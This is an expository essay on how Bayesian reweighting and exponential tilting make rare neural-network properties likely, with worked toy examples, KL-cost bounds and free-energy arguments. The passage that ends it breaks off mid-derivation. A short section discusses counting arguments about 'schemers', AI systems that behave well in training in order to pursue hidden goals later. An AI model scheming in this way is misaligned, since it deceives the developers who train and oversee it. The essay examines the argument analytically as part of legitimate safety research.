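# How reweighting makes rare properties of neural networks likely, and what this says about finding aligned ones

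## What is a rare property of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Weights drawn at random almost always give a useless network. A property is rare if almost no randomly drawn network has it. Adding four-digit numbers correctly is one such property, and acting as the developers intend is very probably another. A rare property can still be likely under a different random process, one that favours some settings of the weights over others. Training on data may be such a process. Physicists and AI safety researchers have used much the same tools to study whether it is, and whether it favours the settings that people want.

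A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curve or threshold to the sum. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Before training, a program initialises the weights by drawing them at random, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution. Training then compares the network's outputs with examples of correct answers. The loss, L, measures how badly the network does per example. For a network that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly moves the weights a little in whatever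 direction lowers the loss on a small batch of examples.

### Prior, property and posterior

Let w be one complete setting of the weights. The prior, P(w), is the probability distribution over w before taking the training data into account. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that if we view training as Bayesian inference, the natural prior is the initialisation distribution.

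We can then define a property as the set A of all weight settings w for which the network has that property, and p = P(A) is the chance that a random draw of w lands in A. This definition requires a yes or no for every possible setting, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the weights produce the property. In practice it also requires a tolerance, such as "within one per cent of perfect accuracy", because any single exact setting of continuous weights has probability zero.

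The data enter through the likelihood, which is the probability that the network with weights w gives to all n correct answers together. This is a product of n probabilities, or equivalently the exponential of the sum of their logarithms, so it equals exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss over the n examples. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the updated distribution over weights. Smith and Le (2017) give a tutorial explanation in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

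Q(w) = P(w) · exp(−nL(w)) / Z

Z is the sum (or integral) of the numerator over all settings, and Q is the posterior. The posterior probability of a property, Q(A), is the share of Q that falls inside A. If the prior is Gaussian, the most probable setting under Q minimises the total loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, a penalty practitioners already use and call weight decay.

A small example is a network with three weights, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible settings. The network takes two on/off inputs, x1 with weight a and x2 with weight b. It outputs 1 if c = 1 and at least one input that is on has a weight of 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. Each weight is set by a fair coin flip, so each setting has a prior probability of 1/8. The property is that the network outputs 1 when only x1 is on. This requires a = 1 and c = 1, but b can be either 0 or 1, so two of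 the eight settings have the property and p = 1/4.

Suppose the task is to copy x1. The training data are three input pairs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with correct answers 1, 0 and 1. The network puts probability 0.9 on its own output and 0.1 on the alternative, so each correct answer multiplies the likelihood by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1.

| a, b, c | Function | Has the property | Prior | Wrong answers | Likelihood | Posterior |
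|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 1, 0, 0 | always 0 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 0, 1, 0 | always 0 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 1, 1, 0 | always 0 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 0, 0, 1 | always 0 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 0, 1, 1 | copies x2 | no | 1/8 | 2 | 0.009 | 1/96 |
| 1, 1, 1 | x1 or x2 | yes | 1/8 | 1 | 0.081 | 9/96 |
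| 1, 0, 1 | copies x1 | yes | 1/8 | 0 | 0.729 | 81/96 |

The two settings with the property hold 90/96, or 15/16, of the posterior, so three examples have raised the property's probability from 25 per cent to about 94 per cent. All eight settings remain, and only their shares have changed. Multiplying a distribution by a non-negative factor at each point and then rescaling it is called reweighting. The posterior is an example of exponential tilting, a form of reweighting in which the factor is e raised to the power of a measured quantity times a strength. Here the quantity is the loss and the strength is −n.

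### From weights to functions

Five of the eight settings compute the same function, which always outputs 0. When c is 0, a and b have no effect on the output, so they can take any value. An even prior over weights therefore produces an uneven prior over functions: 5/8 for "always 0", 1/8 for each of three others, and 0 for the other twelve of the sixteen possible functions of two on/off inputs.

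In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of a network's weights to the function it computes, and measured how uneven the map is. Their network had seven on/off inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up many times, and these were simple, meaning that their tables of outputs compress well. The observed frequencies spanned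 as many orders of magnitude as the sample could show. A curve fitted to them implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most common functions and the rarest, though most of that range is extrapolation.

Real networks have several kinds of redundancy. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, as Smith and Le mention. A layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10^47 orderings. This redundancy multiplies the copies of nearly every function by about the same factor, so it cannot explain why some functions are much more common than others. The toy network is a better guide to that, because its most common function is the one that leaves most weights free to vary.

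The unevenness of the prior over functions depends on the network and its initialisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, switched to units with a different response curve (tanh) and found that drawing the weights from a much wider Gaussian weakened the preference for simple functions. Networks trained from that start did markedly worse on simple tasks. Even then, the simplest functions remained around 10^25 times more probable than the average function. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this skew towards simple functions as a recurring finding for common architectures and initialisations.

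Mingard and colleagues also computed posteriors over functions, using a stricter likelihood than the one in the table, equal to 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. With this likelihood, the data rule out some functions but leave the relative probabilities of the rest as they were under the prior. With a softer likelihood, a function's log posterior probability is its log prior probability plus its log likelihood, up to a constant. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) derives a version of this for very wide networks, in which each function's score is its rarity under the prior plus its loss, and the posterior concentrates on the functions with the lowest score.

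### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" means different things in AI safety and in the physics of learning. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. An aligned network in this sense acts as its developers intend, both in training and outside it.

The physicists Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, define alignment as the average of f times y over test inputs, divided by the average of y squared, where f is the network's output and y is the target function it should learn. A plainer name for this number is overlap with the target. They show that the mean squared test error is at least (overlap − 1)² times the average of y squared, so a network can do well only if its overlap is close to 1. But an overlap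 of 1 doesn't guarantee that a network does well. In the toy example, taken over all four possible inputs, the network that copies x1 has an overlap of exactly 1 with the task. A network's output doesn't affect its overlap where the target is 0, so the network that computes "x1 or x2" also has an overlap of exactly 1, even though it answers (0, 1) wrongly.

Rubin and colleagues find that strong overlap is very improbable under the prior, and they describe a reweighted distribution over weights that makes "good alignment" attainable. By this they mean strong overlap with a target function y, not alignment in the safety sense. Their mathematics would cover intended behaviour if someone could write that behaviour down as y and specify the situations to average over, but no one knows how to do either for a general-purpose AI system. Overlap is also an average over one chosen distribution of inputs,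 and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that networks with the same training loss can reach their answers in essentially different ways and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if all three training examples in the table had been (1, 1) with the answer 1, the network that copies x2 would have fitted them exactly as well as the one that copies x1. The argument still has the same form for alignment in the safety sense: there is a set A, its prior probability is tiny, and some reweighting would make that probability large. Which reweighting would do this, and whether anybody can supply it, must be worked out separately for each property.

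### Why rarity rules nothing out

Scherlis and Belrose estimated how rare networks equivalent to Pythia 31M are. Pythia 31M is a small language model, weak by current standards. They measured how far they could move from its trained weights in random directions before its predictions noticeably changed, and used this to put the chance of drawing an equivalent network from its initialisation distribution at about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. Their method tends to underestimate such probabilities, and they say it is unclear by how much, but the probability would still be tiny if the exponent were off by 100 million. The estimate covers only networks that behave almost exactly like this one. Other networks must predict text equally well in other ways, so the broader property "predicts text as well as Pythia 31M" has a larger p, by an unknown factor, though it is surely still tiny. The estimated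 probability also fell as the network learned more during training, which gives little reason to expect more capable networks to be more common. A tiny probability under the initialisation can't be enough to rule a property out, because it would also rule out every language model in use.

Some arguments about AI risk nonetheless begin from rarity. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has set out a counting argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue ulterior goals later. Many different goals would lead a system to scheme, but only fairly specific ones would make it do well in training without scheming, so in some sense schemers outnumber the other systems that training could produce. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay written in reply, applies the same reasoning to a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992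 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get most other sums wrong. By this reasoning the trained network should fail on new problems, but such networks in fact generalise.

The essay's title claims more than this example can support. The mistake in the addition case is assuming that all functions are equally likely, and we already have good reason to reject that assumption because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. A small P(A) under a network's actual initialisation is better founded. It doesn't predict what training will produce, but it determines how much the data, or something else, must raise the property's probability.

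A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, argues that "random" means nothing until someone specifies the procedure for choosing. For example, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. One commenter objected that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction under almost any procedure, and guessed, purely as an illustration, that a random network has a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. The commenter added that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes that figure. The post's author agreed that counts give some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they resemble how developers train these systems.

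For any rare property, including alignment, we need to ask which distribution over weights makes the property likely and whether trained weights follow that distribution. Finding such a distribution does not guarantee that trained weights follow it. Rubin and colleagues treat the posterior as a standard proxy for networks after long training with SGD, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that SGD does not necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites problems on which gradient methods do better than random sampling.

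Even with eight settings, the probability that training produces a network with the property can differ from the posterior probability. For example, a training procedure might start from a random row of the table and change one weight at a time, but only when the change reduces the number of wrong answers. From six of the eight starting points, it ends at the network that copies x1. From (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), no single change reduces the number of wrong answers, so it stays there. This procedure produces a network with the property three times in four, whereas the posterior probability is fifteen in sixteen.

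## How can reweighting make a rare event common, and what does it cost?

Three training examples raised the probability of a property of the eight-setting network from 25 per cent to about 94 per cent. The properties that matter in real networks start from far smaller probabilities, but reweighting works on them too. It belongs to the theory of large deviations, which studies events whose probabilities shrink exponentially as a system grows. *A basic introduction to large deviations* (Touchette, 2011) describes the goal as changing the distribution so that a rare event becomes typical. Most people who use the method want to estimate small probabilities by simulation, and they correct for the change afterwards. Bayesian learning needs no correction, because the changed distribution is the result it is meant to produce.

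### Exponential tilting

For a measured quantity f(w) and a strength θ, the tilted distribution is

Q(w) = P(w) · exp(θf(w)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(θf(w)) under P. If one setting's f is higher than another's by 1, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^θ. A θ of zero changes nothing, and a negative θ favours low values of f.

The posterior is the case f = −L and θ = n. The formula also works with losses that are not based on a likelihood, and the result is then called a Gibbs posterior. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case in which the loss is minus the log-likelihood of all the data and the strength is 1. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) points out that the formula has the same form as the canonical ensemble, which physicists use to describe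 a system at a fixed temperature. There, f is minus the energy and θ is the inverse of the temperature.

Tilting works on any random outcome, including a trained network's outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, writes something very hard to read. They tilted the distribution over its completions by a standard readability score, sampled from several tilted versions, and used the samples to estimate the probabilities under the original model. The model's weights stayed fixed, whereas Bayesian learning tilts the distribution over weights.

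### A hundred coin flips

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times, and let w be the whole sequence of results. All 2^100 sequences, about 1.3 × 10^30, are equally likely. Let A be the set of sequences with 80 or more heads. It has about 7.1 × 10^20 members, so its probability p is about 5.6 × 10^−10, or one in 1.8 billion, and ln(1/p) is about 21.3 nats.

Let f be the number of heads and let θ = ln 4, about 1.39. Then exp(θf) is 4 raised to the number of heads, so each head multiplies a sequence's weight by 4 and each tail leaves it unchanged. Because the weight is a product with one factor per flip, the flips remain independent after tilting. Heads has four times the weight of tails in each flip, so the tilted distribution is that of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 4/5. The number of heads now averages 80, with a standard deviation of 4, and the probability of 80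 or more is about 0.56.

No sequence has become impossible, and even the most strongly favoured one is still very unlikely. A run of 100 heads is 2.6 × 10^20 times more probable than before, but its probability is still only about 2 × 10^−10. Each of the 5.4 × 10^20 sequences with exactly 80 heads is less likely than that, but together they hold about a tenth of the new distribution. Similarly, a kind of network can dominate a posterior by filling a lot of weight space as well as by fitting the data.

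### Measuring the cost

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far Q has moved from P. It is the average under Q of ln(Q(w)/P(w)), which is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. For one flip of the tilted coin, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats. The divergences of independent flips add, so the total for 100 flips is 19.3 nats.

In large deviation theory, the same expression is the coin's rate function. Touchette shows that, for large n, the chance of getting a fraction s of heads in n flips shrinks roughly as e^(−n × rate). For a fraction of 0.8 in 100 flips, this gives e^−19.3, or 4.3 × 10^−9. That is about eight times the true value, because the formula omits a slowly varying factor.

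"Cost" here means the distance between distributions, not the computing time needed to draw samples from Q, though the size of the tilt can affect that time. *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Exponentially Tilted Distributions* finds that accurately tilting a set of existing samples is fundamentally hard when the original distribution is unbounded, and takes far fewer samples when it is bounded.

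### The posterior as the best trade

Why use an exponential, when any non-negative factor would give a valid reweighting? One answer comes from comparing Q with an arbitrary rival distribution R. Taking logarithms in the tilting formula gives ln P(w) = ln Q(w) − θf(w) + ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(R‖P), the divergence of R from P, and rearranging gives

KL(R‖P) − θ E_R[f] = KL(R‖Q) − ln Z

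where E_R[f] is the average of f under R. On the right, ln Z does not depend on R, and KL(R‖Q) is zero if R is Q and positive otherwise. So the left side reaches its minimum, −ln Z, only when R = Q.

With f = −L and θ = n, the left side becomes n E_R[L] + KL(R‖P). The posterior is therefore the one distribution that minimises n times the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces this result back at least to separate 1975 papers by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan, and says Zellner rediscovered it for statistics in 1988. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) characterises the posterior in the same way for losses that don't come from a likelihood.

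This table shows the trade-off for the eight-setting network. All figures are in nats, and the expected loss is the total over the three examples.

| Distribution over the eight settings | Expected total loss | KL from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, unchanged | 3.89 | 0 | 3.89 |
| Everything on the best setting | 0.32 | 2.08 | 2.40 |
| The posterior | 0.80 | 1.43 | 2.23 |

Putting all the probability on the network that copies x1 gives the lowest loss, 0.48 nats below the posterior's, but increases the divergence by 0.65 nats. With more examples, the loss counts for more, and the best trade-off puts more probability on that network.

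The same identity shows what tilting does most cheaply. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, subtracts the version for Q from the version for R and gets

KL(R‖P) − KL(Q‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + θ(E_R[f] − E_Q[f])

If R and Q have the same average of f, the last term is zero, so R's KL divergence from the original distribution is at least as large as Q's. Every distribution over sequences that averages 80 heads therefore has a divergence of at least 19.3 nats, even if the flips depend on one another.

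### Conditioning on the event

A more direct way to make A common is to condition on it, which sets the probability of each w outside A to zero and multiplies the probability of each w inside A by 1/p. Since ln(Q(w)/P(w)) is then ln(1/p) everywhere in A, the KL divergence from P is exactly ln(1/p), or 21.3 nats for the coin. Yu shows that no distribution lying entirely inside A has a smaller KL divergence from P. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives the same result for the whole Rényi family of divergences, which includes KL. For the networks equivalent to Pythia 31M, the estimate by Scherlis and Belrose would put the KL divergence from conditioning at about 830 million nats.

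Conditioning and tilting give a single flip nearly the same probability of heads. Among sequences of 100 flips with 80 or more heads, the average is 80.3 heads, because about three-quarters of them have exactly 80. Each flip therefore has probability 0.803 of being heads given the rare event, compared with 0.8 under the tilt. Two theorems explain why these probabilities are so close.

Sanov's theorem concerns many independent draws from a distribution P and a condition on how often each result comes up. The probability of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, at a rate per draw equal to the smallest KL divergence from P of any distribution that meets the condition. If the condition is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions that meet it also meets it, the probability is at most e^(−nD) for any number of draws n, where D is that rate. "At least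 80 per cent heads" is convex, so the tilt's 19.3 nats could not exceed the 21.3 nats of conditioning.

The Gibbs conditioning principle describes how the draws are distributed when the condition holds. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of any one draw converges to the distribution that satisfies the condition with the smallest relative entropy from the original. For a condition on an average, this is the tilted distribution. Yu's version requires the condition to be convex and the minimum relative entropy to be the same with or without the condition's boundary. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) credits Csiszár with extending the result to several draws at once, which become independent draws from the tilted distribution in the limit. For example, when a fair coin gives 80 heads in 100 flips, the whole sequence almost always looks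 like flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Sequences with 60 heads in a row followed by 20 heads in 40 flips also meet the condition, but they are a negligible share of the sequences that do.

The agreement is weaker for whole sequences. Under the tilt, 44 per cent of sequences still have fewer than 80 heads, and the conditioned distribution is 1.6 nats from the tilted one. The gap between the two costs also grows, as half the logarithm of the number of flips. A sharper theorem in Yu's paper predicts a gap of 2.0 nats for 100 flips, which matches the exact figures. But the costs grow much faster than the gap. For 80 per cent heads in 10,000 flips, they are about 1,927 and 1,932 nats, a difference of a quarter of one per cent.

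These theorems don't automatically apply to neural networks. The usual initialisation does draw the weights independently, but "at least 80 heads" is a condition on a simple count, whereas a network's behaviour depends on how its weights combine. Papagiannouli and colleagues obtain a comparable result for very wide networks, with the width of the layers taking the place of the number of flips. To get this result, they multiply the loss by the width. Otherwise, the influence of a function's rarity would grow as the network widened while the loss stayed fixed, and the data would have no effect at the scale their theorem describes.

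### The cheapest way to raise one probability

Tilting by the number of heads has a higher cost than necessary if the aim is only to make A more likely, because it also favours 79 heads over 50, which does nothing for A. We can instead multiply the probability of every w in A by the same constant, leave the other probabilities alone and rescale. This is also an exponential tilt, with f equal to 1 inside A and 0 outside. The average of this f is the probability of A, so by the result above, the tilt gives A any chosen probability at the lowest possible cost. As θ goes to infinity, the tilt becomes conditioning on A.

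| Distribution over 100 flips | Average heads | Probability of 80 or more | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50 | 5.6 × 10^−10 | 0 |
| Tilted by the number of heads, θ = ln 4 | 80 | 0.56 | 19.3 |
| Tilted by membership of A | 67 | 0.56 | 11.2 |
| Conditioned on A | 80.3 | 1 | 21.3 |

The distribution tilted by membership is a mixture that yields a sequence from A 56 per cent of the time and an ordinary sequence with about 50 heads otherwise. Tilting by membership is a poor way to raise the average number of heads, since tilting by the number of heads can raise it to 67 with only 5.9 nats. Its practical drawback is that someone has to be able to tell whether each w is in A. This is easy for coin flips, but for a network and a property like alignment, training has to use some other quantity, such as the loss.

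### Two limits on any reweighting

The cost of the third row in that table is a lower limit for every reweighting that reaches the same probability. To see why, write q for Q(A), and split the average that defines KL(Q‖P) into the part inside A and the part outside:

KL(Q‖P) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q K_in + (1 − q) K_out

K_in is the KL divergence between Q and P after conditioning both on A, and K_out is the same for everything outside A. Neither can be negative, so the sum of the first two terms is the smallest divergence that can raise the probability of A from p to q. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the more general result that grouping outcomes together never increases the divergence, which is known as the data processing inequality. When p is tiny, the minimum is roughly q ln(1/p), minus at most ln 2. Raising the probability to 1/2 therefore takes about half as many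 nats as raising it to 1.

The other limit concerns individual points. If no point w becomes more than M times as probable as before, then summing over the points in A gives Q(A) ≤ Mp. So for A to reach probability q, some point must become at least q/p times as probable. For the coin, the two limits are as follows.

| Target probability of 80 or more heads | Least KL cost in nats | Least value of M |
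|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.16 | 18 million |
| 50 per cent | 10.0 | 900 million |
| 99 per cent | 21.0 | 1.8 billion |

The top row shows that a small KL divergence from the prior doesn't guarantee that a rare property stays rare, which matters if the property is harmful. A reweighting can raise an event's probability from one in 1.8 billion to one in a hundred with a divergence of only 0.16 nats, because KL is an average under Q and 99 per cent of Q has hardly changed. The factor M does reflect the change, because it depends only on the point whose probability grew by the largest factor.

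But the limit Mp can also be too loose to be useful. The tilt by the number of heads multiplies the probability of 100 heads in a row by 2.6 × 10^20, so for that tilt Mp is far above 1 and rules nothing out. For a posterior on a task where the network assigns probabilities to a finite set of answers, the likelihood never exceeds 1, so M is at most 1/Z, where Z is the average likelihood under the prior. How small Z gets depends on the training data.

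### What no reweighting can do

For any non-negative weight g(w), exponential or otherwise, the new probability of A is

Q(A) = p × (average of g over A) / (average of g overall)

where both averages are under the prior. In the eight-setting network the average likelihood is 0.405 for the two settings with the property and 0.108 for all eight. The ratio is 3.75, which turns 1/4 into 15/16.

If p is zero, so is Q(A), whatever the weights are. The eight-setting network cannot compute "x1 or x2 but not both", so no number of training examples will give that function a posterior probability above zero. The KL limit gives the same result, since q ln(q/p) grows without bound as p approaches zero. Only changing the prior or the network can help. A probability of 1 in 10 to the power 360 million, by contrast, corresponds to a finite number of nats, so a strong enough reweighting can overcome it.

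The formula also shows that A becomes more likely only if the ratio exceeds 1. If g has the same average inside A as outside, Q(A) stays at p however extreme the weights are. For example, tilting only the first 50 of the 100 flips, with θ = ln 4, produces a KL divergence of 9.6 nats from the original distribution but doesn't change the probability of any event that depends only on the last 50 flips. Making A common requires both the minimum divergence and weights that are higher on average inside A than outside.

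Even when f is related to A, there may be no value of θ that makes A likely. Touchette mentions that this happens for certain events in some processes. Suppose f takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with prior probabilities 0.4995, 0.001 and 0.4995, and A is the event f = 1. A positive θ moves probability to 2 and a negative one moves it to 0, so the probability of A never exceeds its original 0.1 per cent. Tilting by the loss has the same weakness for any property of networks with middling losses.

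Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that the prior alone determines how the posterior is spread along directions in weight space where the likelihood is flat. Two priors can therefore lead to different posteriors along those directions, no matter how much data of the same kind one adds.

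## How much training data does it take to overcome a tiny prior probability?

Each training example multiplies the odds between two kinds of network by some factor. If the examples keep favouring the same kind, the number needed to overcome its low prior probability depends on the logarithm of that probability, so a realistic amount of data can overcome even an extremely small one.

### Posterior odds

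Let A and B be two regions of weight space. The constant Z is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide one posterior probability by the other:

Q(A)/Q(B) = P(A)/P(B) × (average likelihood in A)/(average likelihood in B)

Each average is under the prior within that region. If all the networks in A have about the same training loss L_A, and all those in B have about the same loss L_B, taking logarithms gives

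ln(Q(A)/Q(B)) = ln(P(A)/P(B)) + n(L_B − L_A)

In the eight-setting network, one setting copies x1 and five always output 0, so the prior odds are 1 to 5, or −1.61 nats. The setting that copies x1 gets two more of the three answers right than those that always output 0, and each adds ln 9, or 2.20 nats, to the log odds. The total is 2.79 nats, or odds of 16.2 to 1, which matches the 81/96 and 5/96 in the earlier table.

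Now suppose that A has a prior probability of 10^−1000 and B is everything else, so A starts 2,303 nats behind. Suppose also that A's networks have a loss 0.01 nats lower per example, which means they give the correct answers about 1% more probability than B's do. The odds become even after about 230,000 examples. Around that point, A's share of the posterior rises abruptly, from 1% to 99% within about 920 examples.

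| Prior probability of A | Deficit in nats | Examples needed, advantage 0.01 nats | Examples needed, advantage 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−10 | 23 | 2,300 | 23 |
| 10^−1000 | 2,303 | 230,000 | 2,300 |
| 10^−360,000,000 | 829 million | 83 billion | 829 million |

The last row uses Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for networks equivalent to Pythia 31M. For a language model, each example is one token (a word or part of a word). A network that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so even a weak language model beats almost every random network by more than 1 nat per token. Developers commonly train language models on many billions of tokens.

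These figures assume that all networks in B have the same loss. But B includes some networks that fit the data nearly as well as those in A, so it is harder for A to gain an advantage over them than over typical random networks. As n grows, these well-fitting networks come to dominate B's average likelihood.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

When the loss varies within a region, we can define the region's free energy as

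F(A) = −ln ∫_A P(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

The log posterior odds of A against B are exactly F(B) − F(A), so the region with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. For the whole weight space, F is −ln Z, the minimum of the trade-off between expected loss and KL divergence.

To estimate F, we need to know which weights in a region contribute most to the integral. These are roughly the weights whose loss is within 1/n of the region's lowest loss. Weights with a loss 1/n above the lowest have a total loss one nat higher over n examples, so their likelihood is 37 per cent of the region's maximum. At 10/n above the lowest loss, the likelihood is only 0.005 per cent of the maximum. As n grows, fewer weights fall within 1/n of the lowest loss.

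The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly they run out. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights near a best setting w* whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. The statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient for a model as a whole, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed the local version as a measure of a trained network's complexity.

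In the simplest case, the loss around w* is a bowl that curves upwards in all d directions, and λ is d/2. Neural networks are usually different, because many settings of the weights can compute the same function. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, with an excess loss of a²b². The excess loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2, whereas the two-dimensional bowl a² + b² has λ = 1 and m = 1. With a uniform prior, about 0.8 per cent of settings have an excess loss below one millionth. For the bowl, the share is about ten thousand times smaller.

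Replacing ε by 1/n gives a prior probability of roughly n^−λ for the weights that count, and minus its logarithm is λ ln n. This is the main correction in Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + constant

The formula holds for large n under technical conditions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes it as a generalisation of the Laplace approximation, a standard method that assumes a single bowl-shaped minimum.

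### A lower loss against a higher λ

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 nats per example lower than solution B's, but a λ that is higher by 50. If we ignore the smaller terms, the log odds of A over B after n training examples are 0.001n − 50 ln n.

| Examples | Gain from lower loss, nats | Cost of higher λ, nats | Log odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | −451 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 541 | −491 |
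| 200,000 | 200 | 610 | −410 |
| 671,000 | 671 | 671 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | +309 |

A overtakes B at about 671,000 examples. Until 50,000 examples, A falls further behind B as data is added, because the nth example adds about L + λ/n to a solution's free energy, and for small n the difference in λ/n is larger than the difference in loss. According to Levine, the expected excess loss of the posterior's predictions on new data is also about λ/n. So from 50,000 examples onwards A should predict new examples better than B, but the posterior keeps favouring B until A has recovered the 491 nats it lost earlier.

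The smaller terms can move the crossover a long way. If A's constant is 100 nats higher than B's, for instance because the prior gives A's neighbourhood less probability, the crossover comes at about 778,000 examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that terms of different orders can compete in non-trivial ways.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tests the formula on a network small enough to work out λ exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Its main solutions look like regular polygons when the weights are drawn as arrows in the plane. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to λ. By the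 same count, a difference of 50 in λ corresponds to about a hundred more fixed parameters.

The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at around 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at various dataset sizes and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples they could not classify the samples reliably, and they caution that a formula for large datasets need not be accurate at any particular size. They also tested posterior samples, and ordinary training need not switch at the same point.

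Whether the formula works for large networks is much less clear. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory, the field Watanabe founded) accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't apply to realistic networks. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples grows. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, which is very large in real networks.

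The post also objects that λ depends on exact flatness. For example, if we add a billionth of a² + b² to Levine's a²b², the best setting becomes a single point and λ changes from 1/2 to 1. But with any realistic number of examples, the posterior would behave almost as it did before. The post says something similar happens when a network approximates a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The sizes of the matrix's components typically fall off gradually, with no clear gap between the large and the negligible. Treating the small ones as exactly zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

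If this is right, F(B) − F(A) still gives the log odds, but λ ln n may not be a good estimate of how F grows. The example's figure of 671,000 is reliable only if λ describes the volume of good weights at a scale of about one part in 671,000.

### A minimum sample size for overlap with a target

Both methods so far require knowing the losses of the competing solutions. Rubin and colleagues instead start from the prior probability p that a random network overlaps strongly with a target function, and derive the fewest examples that could make such overlap likely.

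They assume a Gaussian prior over the weights and a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−S/2κ), where S is the sum of squared errors on the training examples. A larger ridge parameter κ penalizes these errors less. They also assume that trained networks are draws from this posterior. For their experiments, they used Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with added noise. Under suitable conditions, it draws weights from the posterior if run for long enough.

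The bound takes two steps. As before, a likelihood of at most 1 limits the posterior probability of strong overlap, Q(A), to p/Z. And Z is an average of exponentials, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of the average, exp(−nk/2κ), where k is a random network's average squared error per training example. Together these give

ln Q(A) ≤ nk/(2κ) − ln(1/p)

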